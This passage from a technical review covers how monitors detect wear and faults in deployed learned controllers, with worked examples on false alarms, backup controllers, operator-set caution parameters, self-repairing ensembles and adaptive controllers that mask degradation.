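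The scores imply that about half the test data came from after the change and that the index flagged about 11% of the healthy data. If only 1% of the data came from after a change, as might happen in a reliable network, precision would fall from 89% to about 8%. The paper gives no average detection delay, so it's unclear which responses there would be time for after an alarm.

The index may have more trouble detecting gradual faults because it updates its healthy reference whenever it finds no drift. Suppose each update moves the reference 1% of the way to the latest reading, while wear moves the readings by 0.01 standard deviations per check. The reference then settles one standard deviation behind the readings. After 1,000 checks the readings have moved ten standard deviations, but an alarm set at three standard deviations would probably not go off. Comparing the readings with a fixed copy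 of the original reference would reveal the wear.

In the design, a rule-based controller takes over after an alarm while the agent retrains on recent data, but Ameur and colleagues tested only the detection.

### Choosing a response

The mildest response to an alarm is to inspect the system. The inspection needs a test demanding enough to reveal the fault, because a drone with a moderately damaged rotor can seem fine while hovering but struggle to fly a figure-eight. If the inspector finds nothing, the alarm may have been false or the test may have been too easy.

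The operator can also restrict the machine to lighter loads or slower movements. This preserves reserve capacity but requires knowing which demands use it up. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, apply the idea to inverters, which connect sources such as solar panels to the power grid. When a command exceeds a soft limit, their controller sends

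(original command + μ × soft limit) / (1 + μ)

where a larger μ gives a more cautious response. With a soft limit of 0.6 and a hard limit of 0.7, an original command of 0.8 becomes 0.69 at μ = 1.2 and 0.62 at μ = 10. The second setting keeps more capacity in reserve but lets the voltage move further from its target. For a robot, restriction can also make monitoring harder. Slow, steady walking provides less varied data, so wear may go unnoticed until someone lifts the restriction.

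Switching to a simpler controller is faster than retraining and needs no new data. Engineers should first check that the backup works on the damaged machine, starting from the state the machine will be in at the switch. In the worn-actuator example, the controller u = −1.1x is still stable when the actuator has lost half its effectiveness. The gentler controller u = −0.37x becomes unstable at a 45% loss, so switching to it would cause the failure the operator wanted to prevent. A backup that reads the same faulty sensor as the original controller may make the same mistake.

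Switching controllers can also come too late. Once the toy robot with worn motors has leaned past its tipping point, no controller can recover it because the motors can't produce enough torque.

A person taking over control needs enough time and an accurate picture of the fault. In the design by Dehghani and colleagues, an operator estimates how much capacity each inverter has left and chooses μ, while the software handles the fast control. The software averages the operator's estimate with the assumption that the inverter is healthy, weighting the estimate by a measure of trust in the operator. If the operator correctly estimates 50% and the weight is 0.6, the software uses 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%, so it still overestimates the remaining capacity. Their analysis shows that a less accurate estimate may require a larger μ to stay within the hard limit, which loosens voltage control. They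 tested the design on one simulated inverter.

Retraining can restore performance if the engineers have data from the changed conditions and a way to score the new policy, but it won't repair a mechanical fault such as a worn gearbox. If a backup is running the machine in the meantime, it may never visit the states where the original policy failed, so the data it collects may not cover them. Engineers also need to test the new policy and record a new baseline before deploying it. For policies that learned from demonstrations, Agia traces successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them, which can help engineers choose what to remove or add.

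### Repairing a policy while it runs

Online adaptation avoids waiting for a separate round of training. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) use a group of networks with memory, each receiving a different random selection of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it can still choose sensible actions.

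Each network proposes an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The controller combines the proposals one at a time, giving a new proposal the weight

k = variance of the combined action so far / (that variance + variance of the new proposal)

Suppose a network with good readings outputs an action of 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and an uncertain network outputs 3 with a variance of 4. The second action gets a weight of 0.25/4.25 = 0.06, so the combined action is 0.65. A plain average would be 1.75. After every step, each network trains towards the combined action, and the most uncertain networks adjust the most. The method needs no reward or expert during this repair.

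The researchers first trained the networks to copy RL policies for simulated robots. They then shifted one joint reading by 0.1 on a four-legged robot, which left every version unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of adaptation, groups whose networks each saw 50% or 70% of the readings recovered to nearly their original performance, but a group whose networks saw every reading did not recover. When a different joint reading was set to zero, the 50% group recovered only partly. In a third test, noise grew steadily on two readings from HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. With adaptation, it traveled further but still collapsed.

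A hundred episodes is a long time for a real robot to be unable to walk. Lemmel and colleagues tested only sensor faults in simulation. They leave to later work mixed faults in several sensors and shifts that depend on the robot's actions. Several faults at once could be much harder to handle. If each of ten networks receives each reading with probability 0.5, the chance that every network receives at least one faulty reading is 0.1% with one faulty sensor, 6% with two and 26% with three. Without an unaffected network to follow, the group could train itself towards a bad action.

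### Can adaptation hide a worsening fault?

An adaptive controller can hide a fault more completely than a fixed one. Suppose the controller in the worn-actuator example adapts its gain, the multiplier applied to the deviation, to cancel the wear exactly. The gain rises from 1.1 to 1.38 when effectiveness falls to 0.8, to 2.2 at 0.5 and to 5.5 at 0.2. The closed-loop coefficient stays at 0.10, so the reward and the deviation's variance and lag-1 autocorrelation stay at their healthy values. But the average squared command rises from 1.2 to 31. If the actuator accepts commands no larger than 5, the loop will regularly hit that limit by the time effectiveness reaches 0.2.

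The fault shows up in the gain and the commands, so an operator of an adaptive controller should log how far its parameters have moved and limit how far they may move without an inspection. The operator can run a frozen copy of the original policy on the same observations, without letting it control the machine, and compare its commands with the controller's. A dynamics model that includes the command could also detect the wear, because each command now moves the machine less than it did.

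*Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) shows how a controller can adapt to a fault without anyone identifying it. The controller opens and closes valves between the six fuel tanks of a simulated cargo aircraft. After every 512 steps of operation, it updates a learned model of the fuel system and trains on that model for 2,048 steps. With one engine badly degraded, it balanced the fuel better than leaving the valves all open or all closed. The aim is to keep a system working until maintenance, but the maintenance crew would need another way to find out about the engine.

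Adaptation can also do damage. Dehghani and colleagues warn that when actuators lose strength, an adaptive controller may misinterpret the resulting errors and adjust its parameters until the loop becomes unstable. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled data and sometimes collapse to near-zero accuracy without any outward sign. The paper treats adaptation as a temporary measure and pairs it with a test for harm based on the model's own uncertainty. Because each update can change what a given level of uncertainty means, the test's cutoff is reset each time using the original labelled data. A controller that keeps adapting would need similar checks on its monitor.

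### Evidence from real machines

The measured evidence for early warning with frozen RL policies comes mostly from simulation. Greenberg and Mannor, Hafez and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues all tested their monitors on simulated machines. They knew when each fault began and could record as many healthy episodes as they needed. Factory operators may have neither advantage, and their machines also go through repairs, seasonal changes and several faults at once.

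The strongest evidence from hardware comes from controllers that weren't trained with reinforcement learning. The drones that flew with damaged propellers had conventional controllers, and the robot arms in the tests of Sentinel and FIPER had learned from demonstrations. These experiments show that monitors can detect trouble in real machines, but they don't establish false alarm rates over months of ordinary work.

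Meta and Cursor have described learned agents in live products. Cursor's account covers every step from a warning sign to a corrected reward. But these agents were still learning, and neither company gives a false alarm rate for its warning signs.

Laws and standards leave most of the choices to operators. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but it sets no maximum detection delay or false alarm rate. In telecommunications, Ameur and colleagues find that the standards bodies 3GPP and ETSI have brought machine learning into their specifications but paid little attention to how agents deteriorate after deployment.
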